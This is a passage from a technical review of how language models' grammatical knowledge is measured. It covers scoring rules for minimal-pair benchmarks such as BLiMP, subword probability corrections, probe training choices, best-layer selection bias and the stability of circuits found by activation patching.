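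For the full benchmark, sampling error is usually small compared with the variation between training runs. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained five models with a billion weights each, some of which write out a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words. The models' BLiMP scores ranged from 79.65% to 81.79%. Wang and colleagues gave bootstrap intervals for eleven other tasks but not for BLiMP. If the 67,000 pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.15 points, and the grouping assumed above would raise it only to about 0.4. However, they trained each design only once, and in Yamaguchi's study BLiMP scores varied by 1.6 points across three seeds. The ranking of the best and worst models would therefore probably hold on a new draw of sentences, but it might change if the models were retrained.

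### Whole sentences and critical words

Scores can differ even when the sentences are the same. The original BLiMP paper reports 81.5% for the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 in its main table, but in its discussion of model size it reports 84%, plus or minus one point, for all four versions of GPT-2. Since the sentences are the same, the difference must come from the scoring, the copy of the model or a mistake in reporting.

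A left-to-right model assigns a sentence S a log probability by adding up the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

log P(S) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(last word | all earlier words)

BLiMP compares this total for the two sentences. The words before the point of difference contribute equally to both totals, so the result depends on the critical word and everything after it. An alternative is to compare the critical word alone.

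The two rules can give different results. Suppose that after "The cats" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.06 and "are" 0.04, and that "numerous" has a probability of 0.001 after "is" and 0.01 after "are". The probability of "is numerous" is then 0.06 × 0.001, or 0.00006, and that of "are numerous" is 0.04 × 0.01, or 0.0004. The model therefore fails when scored on the critical word but passes when scored on the whole sentence.

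Another method keeps the critical word the same and changes what comes before it, for example by comparing the probability of "eats" after "The cat" and after "The cats". Warstadt and colleagues tried all three methods on the parts of BLiMP that allow them. Average scores were similar, and they saw no strong argument against using whole sentences alone, but scores in some categories did change. Transformer-XL, an early transformer trained on Wikipedia, did much worse on subject-verb agreement with whole-sentence scoring, apparently because irrelevant words at the end often reversed its preference at the verb. GPT-2 did better with whole sentences on binding, which governs words like "himself". For a claim about agreement, the critical word is the cleaner measure, but many BLiMP paradigms have no single word that determines which sentence is acceptable.

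The models Wang and colleagues studied assign probabilities to the brackets that mark phrases as well as to the words, so it is unclear whether a sentence's score should include the brackets. On eight multiple-choice tasks unrelated to syntax, leaving them out raised one model's average by 2.2 points and another's by 0.6. The 2.2-point gain understates how many answers changed. For that model, 7.5% of answers went from wrong to right and 5.3% from right to wrong, or about one answer in eight overall.

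Wang and colleagues summed the probabilities of each BLiMP sentence under up to 300 possible structures. Two of their designs can represent different structures with the same sequence, so the sum may count that sequence several times. They note that the BLiMP scores for these two designs still need to be checked.

### Sentence length and the first word

Every extra word lowers a sentence's total probability, so researchers sometimes divide the log probability by the sentence's length in tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model reads). This can reverse a result. If the grammatical sentence has a log probability of −30 over 10 tokens and the ungrammatical one has −31 over 11 tokens, the grammatical sentence has the higher total but the lower average (−3.0 versus −2.8).

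The two sentences in a BLiMP pair have equal length only when counted in entries from BLiMP's own vocabulary, where "drop by" is one entry. Models often split a word into several tokens, and may split "disgusts" but not "disgust", so the two sentences can differ in token count. Papers do not always make clear whether they scored sentences by a total or an average over tokens. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), for example, describes its BLiMP scoring with a sentence total and a measure derived from an average as if they were interchangeable, and its worked example uses averages. The choice can affect the result only when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens.

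Another correction also allows for rare words. The syntactic log-odds ratio subtracts the log probability that the words would have from their general frequency alone, and then divides by length:

SLOR(S) = [ log P(S) − log P(words of S from frequency alone) ] / length of S

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues scored the LI-Adger sentences with their simplest model, which looks back only two words, using both plain log probabilities and SLOR. With log probabilities, the model's ratings varied by 0.331 standard deviations within a set of eight sentences, which was closer to the human figure of 0.288 than any neural model came. With SLOR, they varied by 0.599, further from the human figure than any neural model's ratings.

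Researchers must also decide how to handle the first word, because a left-to-right model predicts each word from the words before it. They can insert a special marker at the start of the text, which gives the model something to predict from, or leave the first word unscored. If a pair begins "This casserole" and "These casserole", leaving out the first word removes part of the contrast. If both sentences begin with the same word, its probability cancels out, but the marker may still affect later predictions. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, had to change the default of a popular scoring library, minicons, to add the marker for GPT-2. Two researchers who score the same sentences with that library could therefore use different settings unintentionally.

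### From tokens to words

Agreement tests concern words, but models predict tokens. Most current tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, attach the space between two words to the start of the second. The token " mat" could then be the whole word "mat" or the start of "matron", so multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens overestimates the probability of any word that could also be the start of a longer one.

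In separate papers, Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, and Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, arrived at the same correction. Let B be the probability that the next token begins a new word or ends the text. Then

P(word | context) = P(tokens of word | context) × B(after the word) / B(before the word)

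The numerator counts only the cases in which the word ends. The denominator removes the probability that the previous word ended, which is already included in that word's probability. Oh and Schuler prove that without this correction, the probabilities of all possible next words can add up to more than one.

The consequences for agreement can be serious. Suppose a tokeniser keeps " disgust" whole but splits "disgusts" into " disgust" and "s". After "This casserole", the model gives " disgust" a probability of 0.010 and then gives "s" 0.9. The uncorrected figures are 0.010 for the plural form and 0.009 for the singular, so the model appears to make an error. In fact, no model could pass, because the singular's figure is the plural's multiplied by a number no greater than one. Now suppose that the remaining 0.1 goes to tokens that begin a new word, and that a new word almost always follows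 "disgusts". The correction reduces the plural to 0.001 and leaves the singular at about 0.009, so the model passes. (The denominator is the same for both forms and doesn't affect the comparison.)

Whole-sentence scores largely avoid this problem. Multiplying the corrections for all the words cancels each word's numerator with the next word's denominator, leaving almost nothing except a factor for the end of the sentence. BLiMP's standard scores should therefore change very little, while scores for a critical word can change a lot if the tokeniser splits one of its forms. Newman and colleagues avoided split forms by keeping only verbs with two single-token forms, which meant dropping more than half of their list.

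Neither paper measured the correction's effect on minimal pairs. Both mainly tested how well a model's probabilities predict human reading times. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction slightly improved the predictions, while Oh and Schuler found that it made them worse, even though both used Pythia models and two of the same collections of reading data. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because of the other variables in their statistical models.

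### Scoring models that fill in blanks

Masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa fill in blanks instead of predicting from left to right, so they can't use the left-to-right sum. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, adopted a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). The researcher hides each token in turn, records the log probability that the model gives to the correct token, and adds up the results:

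PLL(S) = sum over all tokens t of log P( t | all the other tokens of S )

The sum is not the logarithm of a true sentence probability, because each token helps to predict the others. In an agreement pair, changing "is" to "are" alters both the verb's score and the subject's, because the model uses the verb to predict the subject.

Words that consist of several tokens cause a further problem. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". With only "so" hidden, the other two pieces make it easy to guess, so a rare word gets an inflated score. Kauf and Ivanova corrected this by hiding the current token together with all later tokens of the same word:

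corrected PLL(S) = sum over all tokens t of log P( t | S without t and the later tokens of t's word )

They also tried hiding the whole word every time, which tends to penalise rare words too heavily. Each rule gives different BLiMP scores:

| Model | Original PLL | Later tokens of the word hidden | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 84.2% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| BERT large | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
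| RoBERTa base | 85.4% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

The differences are modest but large enough to reverse a ranking. The larger BERT beats the smaller one by 0.6 points under the original rule and loses by 0.5 points when the whole word is hidden. Salazar and colleagues reported that masked models beat GPT-2 on BLiMP by up to 3.9 points. The choice among these three rules moves a single model's score by as much as 2.4 points, so that lead is hard to attribute entirely to better grammar. Kauf and Ivanova's correction is better justified because it removes a known source of inflation and its scores agree better with those of left-to-right models. A higher BLiMP score alone would not be a good reason to prefer it.

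### Asking the model for a judgement

Researchers can also ask the model a question, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and record its answer. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models*, compared this approach with measuring probabilities directly in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Direct measurement generally gave better results, and the two methods agreed less the more the question differed from next-word prediction. To answer, a model must interpret the question and report on its own language as well as process the sentence, so Hu and Levy argue that a wrong answer can't establish that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

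A dispute in PNAS was about this point. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. The answers were often yes for ungrammatical sentences and changed when the question was repeated, and the researchers concluded that the models failed to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) used the same material but compared the probabilities of matched sentences. On this measure the models did very well on most constructions. The main exception was sentences with clauses nested inside one another, which people also find hard.

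The two results are compatible, because a strong tendency to say yes lowers a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions but doesn't affect its accuracy on pairs. A model that says yes to 95% of grammatical sentences and 60% of ungrammatical ones would have a yes-or-no accuracy of only 67.5%. Under the standard psychological model of such judgements, which assumes normally distributed evidence with equal spread for both kinds of sentence, the same ability to tell them apart would give about 84% on pairs.

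Leivada, Dentella and Günther replied that this comparison applies different standards to people and models. The human participants had judged one sentence at a time, and researchers cannot read probabilities directly from people. The objection is fair against the claim that models judge sentences as people do, and the unstable answers are still evidence of how those models respond. It is weaker against the claim that the models' predictions follow grammatical rules, because the probabilities measure those predictions directly.

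The models in this exchange date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the choice of method still matters. The Qwen3 model that Lu and colleagues tested answered questions in words, and it did far worse on control verbs than a probe of its activations. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to matched sentences would help show whether it failed to use the information the probe found or only failed to report it. Researchers often have to use prompting for commercial models that return text without full probabilities. If they compare such a model with an open one scored by probability, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the method.

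## Choices made in training a probe

A behavioural score depends on the model, the test sentences and the scoring rule. A probe's score also depends on how the researcher designs and trains the probe, so two teams can report different scores from the same activations.

### From activations to a score

To probe for the grammatical number of the subject in "The key to the cabinets is on the table", a researcher first has to pick a layer and the words whose activations the probe will use. If the tokeniser splits a word, researchers usually average the activations of its tokens.

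Researchers then choose the form of the probe. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, while a probe with a hidden layer can also respond to combinations of numbers. Either kind needs labelled training sentences, a seed that sets its starting weights and a rule for when to stop training. Researchers may also add regularisation, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training set, for instance by penalising large weights. They also need a metric, such as the share of test items that the probe labels correctly.

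Studies differ widely on these settings. Lu and colleagues trained probes to identify who leaves in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave". They trained on 47 items at a time, made 100 passes over the data, and put no penalty on the weights. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, made three passes over datasets that mostly had more than 100,000 training examples. They also used dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off some values during training.

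The choice of which words' activations to use can by itself change a probe's score a great deal. For the smaller instruction-tuned Qwen3 model, Lu and colleagues got 84.7% at the best layer when the probe used the activations of both names, but 45.8% when it used the first name and the verb "leave". Adding the verb to both names lowered the score to 70.1%, probably because the extra inputs gave the probe more ways to fit the 47 training items by accident.

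### The structural probe

Grammatical number is a property of one word, but much of syntax concerns links between words. Linguists often draw these links as a dependency tree. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the tree links "mouse" to "moves", "cat" to "mouse", "by" to "cat", and each "the" to its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "mouse" is at distance 1 from "moves" and "cat" is at distance 2.

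Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to look for these distances in a model's activations. If h_i and h_j are the activations of two words, the probe's predicted distance is

d(i, j) = ||B(h_i − h_j)||²

Here B is a matrix, a grid of numbers that training adjusts. It turns the difference between the two activations into a new and usually shorter list of numbers, and the rest of the formula squares these numbers and adds them up. Training looks for the B that makes the following error as small as possible, averaged over the training sentences:

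error for a sentence = average over all word pairs of | tree distance − d(i, j) |

Squared distances between word vectors can exactly match the number of links between words in any parse tree. This works if each link has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and linked words are one unit apart along it. Two words with k links between them then differ by one unit in each of k directions, so by Pythagoras their squared distance is k. Unsquared distances can't reproduce every tree. If a verb has three dependents, each must be at distance 1 from the verb and 2 from the other two, so the verb would have to lie halfway between every pair of them, which is impossible.

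To read off a tree, the researcher links the two words with the smallest predicted distance, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The result is a minimum spanning tree. The usual score ignores the direction of the links:

score = correct links in the predicted tree / links in the true tree

A probe can score well and still miss the link between a verb and its subject, which an agreement study needs. Suppose the probe puts "cat" at 0.9 from "moves", "mouse" at 1.0 from "cat" and "mouse" at 1.3 from "moves", and gets the other three links right. The procedure joins "cat" to "moves" and "mouse" to "cat", then skips "mouse" and "moves" because that link would close a loop. The probe gets four of the five links right, or 80%, but misses the one between "moves" and its subject, "mouse".

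*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) used DepProbe, a version of the probe that also predicts the direction of each link and its grammatical label, and that uses ordinary distance instead of squared distance. On English text, it labelled 85.9% of words correctly from RoBERTa's activations and 82.4% from GPT-2's. It attached 70.9% of words to the right head from RoBERTa's activations and 53.1% from GPT-2's. An earlier study by Eisape and colleagues used a probe that ignored direction and labels, and found GPT-2 about as good as masked models. How much worse GPT-2 looks than RoBERTa therefore depends on the probe and the metric.

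The amount of training data matters too. Arps and colleagues trained a probe on each language's treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-checked trees, and found that scores depended largely on the treebank's size. A low score for one language may therefore reflect the size of its treebank more than the model.

### A bias toward nearby words

An average over a whole corpus can also hide a simple shortcut. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on activations from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, using nearly 12,000 English sentences. They also trained an extended version that predicts the direction and type of each syntactic link. They then tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 generated sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

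The probes were less accurate when linked words were further apart. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb without introducing another noun, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep inside a sentence's structure. The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probes were not simply picking up common phrases.

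One distractor was enough to cause errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. A tree has no loops, so the predicted tree then leaves out the true link between the nouns. These errors were more common when the distractor had the same number as the subject. Agreement tests usually show the opposite pattern, because a distractor with the same number as the subject favours the correct verb form. A researcher who used "hard" sentences from a behavioural test to challenge a structural probe would therefore have chosen the sentences on which the probe makes fewer errors.

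Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the training data are partly responsible, since most of the links in them join neighbouring words. The model may also represent syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or it may get the structure wrong. Their results don't separate these causes. The probes still found far more links than a baseline that relies on word position, so nearness explains only part of their success. Even so, a score from a corpus with short links will not carry over to one with long links, even if the model and the probe stay the same.

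### What the probe can learn by itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the task instead of revealing what the language model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure this. In a control task for parts of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The measure they derived from this is

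selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task, while a larger probe scores 96% and 92%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 4 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe. Hewitt and Liang found that simpler probes were more selective, and many later researchers have preferred linear probes for this reason.

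Voita and Titov (2020) addressed the same problem with description length. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe helps because the sender only needs to correct its errors, but the probe itself also has to be described:

description length = −sum of log₂ P(correct label | activation) + cost of describing the probe

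A representation from which the labels are easy to extract gives a short description length. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo, an early language model, was not clearly more accurate than a version with random weights on four of seven datasets, but its description lengths were much shorter.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the idea that probing should measure how much syntactic information the activations contain. A model computes its activations from the sentence, and no computation can add information about the sentence's structure that the sentence did not already have. In terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing tells us about another,

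I(syntax; activations) ≤ I(syntax; sentence)

If different sentences always give different activations, the activations contain as much information as the sentences. This can be true of a model with random weights as well as a trained one, so the amount of information can't be used to tell them apart. Any single probe also only estimates a lower bound on this amount. The most accurate probe available therefore gives the best estimate, which contradicts the advice to prefer simple probes.

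The objection is correct about information in this technical sense. But most researchers who train probes want to know how easily a simple procedure can extract the structure, and selectivity and description length are both relevant to that. Ease of extraction always depends on the kind of probe, so neither measure describes the language model alone. To reproduce either result, another team needs the same type of probe and the same training data.

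### Words that appear in both training and test data

Memorisation helps a probe when the test data repeat the training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra looked for such repetition in 17 datasets for edge probing, a family of tests in which the probe receives the activations of one or two words or phrases and must predict a label. In one part-of-speech dataset, 90% of test items had also appeared in the training data with only a single label, so a probe could label all of them by memorising the label of each word.

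Even a transformer with random weights gives different words different activations, so a probe trained on those activations can memorise words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the memorisable items and compared pretrained BERT with a version with random weights. On the part-of-speech dataset, the linear probe's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80% for the pretrained model and from about 63% to 26% for the random one. The table shows the scores after this removal for the part-of-speech dataset and three others that concern syntactic links. EWT and PTB are English treebanks.

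| Task | Memorisable items removed | Linear probe: pretrained / random | Probe with a hidden layer: pretrained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (EWT) | 90% | 80% / 26% | 80% / 31% |
| Type of link between two words (EWT) | 38% | 69% / 33% | 81% / 42% |
| Whether two words are linked (EWT) | 42% | 67% / 63% | 79% / 73% |
| Whether two words are linked (PTB) | 68% | 64% / 63% | 87% / 80% |

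Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that biased datasets explain much of the earlier similarity between pretrained and random models, and that ordinary probes work once the bias is gone. The first two rows support this. The filter somewhat favours pretrained models, though, because the remaining part-of-speech items are words that are new or have had more than one label, and context helps most with these words.

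The last two rows are harder to reconcile with their conclusion. When the task was to say whether two words are linked, the random model came within 7 points of the pretrained one. On PTB, a hidden-layer probe on random activations (80%) beat a linear probe on pretrained ones (64%), so the form of the probe mattered more than whether the language model had been trained. The design of the linear probe helps explain its low scores. It averaged the two words' activations, so its output was the sum of a separate contribution from each word, and it could not compare them as the structural probe does by squaring their difference.

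Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether description length is needed for large datasets. With n examples and a linear probe that has p weights, the probe's own description length is roughly (p/2) × log n for both pretrained and random activations. Any difference in total length must then come from how well the probe fits the labels. The argument is reasonable for simple probes with plenty of data, and they don't extend it beyond that.

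Lu and colleagues' small benchmark has a similar weakness. All eight of its German "promise" sentences use the same main verb, so a probe could learn which person that verb selects without finding any general relation. To check, they held out every sentence with a given main verb and tested the probe on those. When the probe used only the activation at the verb, its accuracy on "promise" sentences fell from 100% to 88.9% for the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model and by at least 30 points for all six smaller models. These included the small Qwen3 model whose probe score of 90.3% had contrasted with its answers. That probe would have scored at most about 60% on verbs it had not seen, so much of the gap between its score and the model's answers may come from memorised verbs.

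### Controls and agreement between methods

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* that controls can also make different methods agree better. They used four methods, none of which involves training a probe, to rank the 144 attention heads in BERT and RoBERTa by how well each head picks out a grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its subject. Two methods measure how strongly a head connects two words, and the other two hide one word and find the word whose attention changes most.

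Without controls, rankings from the first pair of methods had little in common with rankings from the second. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded 0.38 for BERT and 0.49 for RoBERTa. Ma and colleagues then added two controls. One replaces a word with an ungrammatical form, such as "introduction" for "introduced", and the other labels two unrelated words as if they were a verb and its subject. Ma and colleagues moved heads that still connected the words down the ranking, because such heads are probably responding to words that often occur together.

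They report that this raised the correlations by more than 0.1. The rankings also depended less on the choice of sentences. When they divided the test data by sentence length, number of clauses and distance between the words, correlations between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.22 to 0.38 without controls and from 0.75 to 0.96 with both controls.

Better agreement does not prove that the rankings are right, since similar penalties could lead two methods to the same wrong answer. A separate test gives some evidence that the correction improved the rankings. On sentences where the related words rarely occur together, the top-ranked heads found the right word more often after the correction, by 9.2 points for BERT and 4.1 for RoBERTa. Ma and colleagues tested only attention-based methods in English, so it is unclear how much the same controls would help trained probes.

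### How much the probe seed matters

With plenty of training data, a probe's random seed seems to matter very little. Arps and colleagues trained DepProbe with three seeds in each of five languages. They tested every probe on ordinary sentences and on five sets of nonsense sentences, made by replacing the content words with others that fit the same grammatical slots. The largest standard deviation across seeds was 0.35 percentage points. The variation was smallest for German and Russian, which have the largest treebanks of the five. Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained three copies of each of their probes and found the scores within 0.1% of their average.

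Lu and colleagues' results look very different. The table gives accuracies over three seeds for five of their seven models, each at the layer and choice of words with the best average.

| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 100% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 83.3% | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 60.4% | 47.9% | 62.5% |
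| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 64.6% | 60.4% | 72.9% |

On the benchmark's 48 items, the three Gemma-4 E4B scores correspond to 29, 23 and 30 correct answers. At this accuracy, drawing a fresh sample of 48 items would give a standard error of about 7 points, but every seed was tested on the same items, so the differences between seeds come from training the probe. Lu and colleagues report a standard deviation across seeds of 6.4 points, calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by three, the number of seeds. The usual correction for a small sample divides by two instead and gives 7.9 points.

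This is probably because each probe had thousands of inputs and only 47 training items. Many different sets of weights can separate so few items perfectly, and the seed influences which set the probe learns. Most of these sets also get the held-out item right if the model encodes the answer clearly, as the larger Qwen3 seems to, but they give different answers if the signal is weak or absent. Llama's identical scores don't prove stability, since three probes can each get 30 items right without getting the same 30 right.

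Seeds can also change conclusions about when in training, or in which layer, a property appears. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained standard linear probes on checkpoints from a single training run of OLMo-2, an open model with a billion weights. The probes mostly tested for moral content rather than syntax. In one test, which required combining several words, the property first became detectable somewhere between steps 4,000 and 7,000, depending on the seed. In a larger model, the layer with the highest accuracy also changed with the probe seed.

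### Picking the best layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the highest score. If they pick the layer on the same data that they use for the final score, the score will tend to be too high, because the winning layer is partly the one with the luckiest errors. If every layer has the same true accuracy and the errors are independent, the expected result is approximately

highest score ≈ true accuracy + c × standard error

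where c is about 1.5 for 10 layers and 1.9 for 24. Suppose a model has 24 layers, each with a true accuracy of 80%. With 200 test items the standard error is 2.8 points, so the best layer will score about 85.5% on average. With 20,000 items, it will score about 80.5%. Neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between the errors at any two layers is 0.75, the inflation halves, and the first figure becomes about 83%.

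Lu and colleagues took the best score across all layers and five choices of words, or 200 probes for a model with 40 layers. On 48 items, the best of 200 independent probes that only guessed would score about 70%. Even if the probes overlapped so much that they amounted to only ten independent tries, the best would score about 61%. The best scores for Gemma-4 E4B (60.4%) and the instruction-tuned Llama (62.5%) are therefore no evidence that these models encode the answer. Taking the best of many guesses could not produce the near-perfect scores of the larger Qwen3.

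The selection also affects their comparison between methods. They report that probes did at least as well as a readout through the model's own output layer, and that the readout did at least as well as the model's answers. But the probe score is the best of five times as many tries as the readout score, and the score for answers is a plain average of two question formats. Chance alone would tend to produce that order. It could explain the small gaps they found, but not some of the larger ones.

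Arps and colleagues also chose layers on their test data, following earlier work. This probably did little harm, because the English test set has about 25,000 words and the formula gives an inflation of little more than half a point for a 24-layer model. Their setup is harder to reproduce because they describe it inconsistently. For multilingual BERT, they report in the main text that they used layer 6 to predict links and layer 7 to predict labels, but they reverse the two layers in the appendix.

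Sometimes no layer is much better than average. In the OLMo-2 run, a simpler probe averaged about 95% across all 16 layers by step 4,000, so no layer could beat the average by more than about 5 points. Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring how much random noise can be added to the activations before the probe fails, because this continues to change after accuracy levels off. But the results depend on whether they are corrected for the scale of the activations, which is easy to overlook. Activations in late layers were about eight times as large as in early ones, so the same amount of noise disturbed them less. Late layers appeared 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones before the correction, and about twice as robust after it.

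The standard way to avoid inflation is to choose the layer on a separate validation set, which large treebanks include, and use the test set only once. A benchmark of 48 items is too small to divide, but a researcher can hold out each item in turn and choose the layer using only the other 47. Lu and colleagues suggest that their test on unseen verbs limits the inflation, but that test evaluates the chosen layer on the same 48 items they used to choose it.

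## Finding a circuit in one trained model

A probe can show that a layer encodes the subject's number, but not which parts of the model use that information to choose the verb form. Circuit discovery searches for those parts in a model whose weights stay fixed, but the circuit it finds can still change with the example sentences, the sentence pattern and the search settings.

### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

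Each attention head or block of neurons in a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. Circuit searches therefore treat the transformer as a network, with an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges under this scheme. The search scores the edges and keeps a small share of them.

Suppose the clean prompt is "The key to the cabinets" and the corrupted prompt is "The keys to the cabinets". The researcher applies activation patching to one edge at a time, so the model runs on the clean prompt while that edge delivers its value from the corrupted prompt. Let G be the agreement gap in favour of the verb that is correct for the clean prompt. Then

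effect of an edge = G(clean prompt, with this edge's value from the corrupted prompt) − G(clean prompt)

If the gap is +3 normally and +2.4 with the edge patched, the effect is −0.6. An effect near zero means the edge has little influence on the choice of verb in this example.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of prompts and averages each edge's effects. To form the circuit, the researcher keeps either the edges whose average effect, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold, or a fixed number of edges with the largest averages. The researcher usually drops edges that no longer connect to anything. To test the circuit, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model still behaves as it normally does, the circuit is faithful on that example.

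When a cutoff determines which edges to keep, a tiny difference in scores can change the circuit. For example, if a researcher keeps the top 20 edges, and the 20th and 21st have average effects of 0.101 and 0.099, a few new example sentences could easily swap them.

### Faster ways to score the edges

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), measuring the effects exactly takes two runs of the model per edge and example. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 examples, that is about 65 million runs. Most researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients. Here, a gradient is how fast the agreement gap changes as the value on an edge changes. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges at once.

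Edge attribution patching (EAP) assumes that the slope at the clean prompt holds all the way to the corrupted one:

EAP score = (corrupted value − clean value) × slope at the clean prompt

If the corrupted value is higher by 3 and the slope is −0.2, the estimated effect is −0.6. (An edge really delivers a list of numbers, so the method does this for each number and adds up the results.) The estimate is poor if the slope changes along the way. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the slope over several steps between the two prompts, usually by blending the numbers that represent their words at the model's input:

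EAP-IG score = (corrupted value − clean value) × average slope between the two prompts

ACDC, a slower method, patches edges one after another instead of ranking them by estimated effect. It permanently removes an edge if patching it changes the output by less than a threshold, so whether an edge is removed depends on which edges have already been removed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, needed about 736 GPU hours to extract 75 circuits this way.

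Their account of the threshold could mislead anyone who tried to reimplement it. They describe the rule in words as a limit on how much one removal changes the output, but their formula limits the total divergence from the full model. Their finished circuits have divergences of 0.21 to 0.71, more than a hundred times the thresholds they used, so the code presumably follows the description in words.

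### How similar are two circuits?

Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Suppose two circuits have 20 edges each and share 12. Together they contain 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 different edges, so the index is 12/28, or 0.43, even though each circuit shares 60% of its edges with the other. If two 20-edge circuits are identical, replacing one edge in one of them lowers the index from 1 to 19/21, or 0.90.

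The index also depends on circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction f of the model's edges have an expected overlap of about f/(2 − f). This is almost zero for circuits of 20 edges out of 32,491, but 0.18 for circuits with 31% of the edges, the share in ACDC's circuits for a copying task in the smallest Pythia model. For two circuits of one edge each, the index can only be 0 or 1.

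### Redrawing the examples

Méloux and colleagues measured how much a circuit changes when only the examples change. For each combination of model and task, they created 100 bootstrap datasets by resampling the examples with replacement, ran EAP-IG on each, and compared every pair of resulting circuits. The mean Jaccard index over all models and tasks was 0.561.

That average covers agreement and two other tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the greater-than task, it completes a range of years with a later year. The table lists each task separately and includes the circuit error, which is the share of examples on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

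| Task | Llama-3.2-1B: overlap / error | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: overlap / error | GPT-2 small: overlap / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.08 |
| Indirect object | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.11 |
| Greater-than | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.21 | not reported |

Agreement circuits were more stable than the others. Two 25-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.69 share about 20 edges. But even in the two Llama models, the overlap was below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. The agreement prompts were also simple, differing only in whether a noun was singular or plural, so sentences with distractors might give less stable circuits.

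The perfect score for GPT-2 small is much less impressive than it looks, because the circuit appears to have only one edge, as in the agreement circuit that Méloux and colleagues report for this model with the standard settings. They also report a divergence of exactly zero between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is hard to reconcile with the two giving different outputs on 6% of examples. It seems safer to leave this result out, which makes the average over the remaining seven combinations 0.50.

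Part of the instability comes from real differences between examples. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and found that an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent examples would reduce a standard deviation equal to the mean to a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify an edge far above the cutoff, but not to rank edges close to it correctly.

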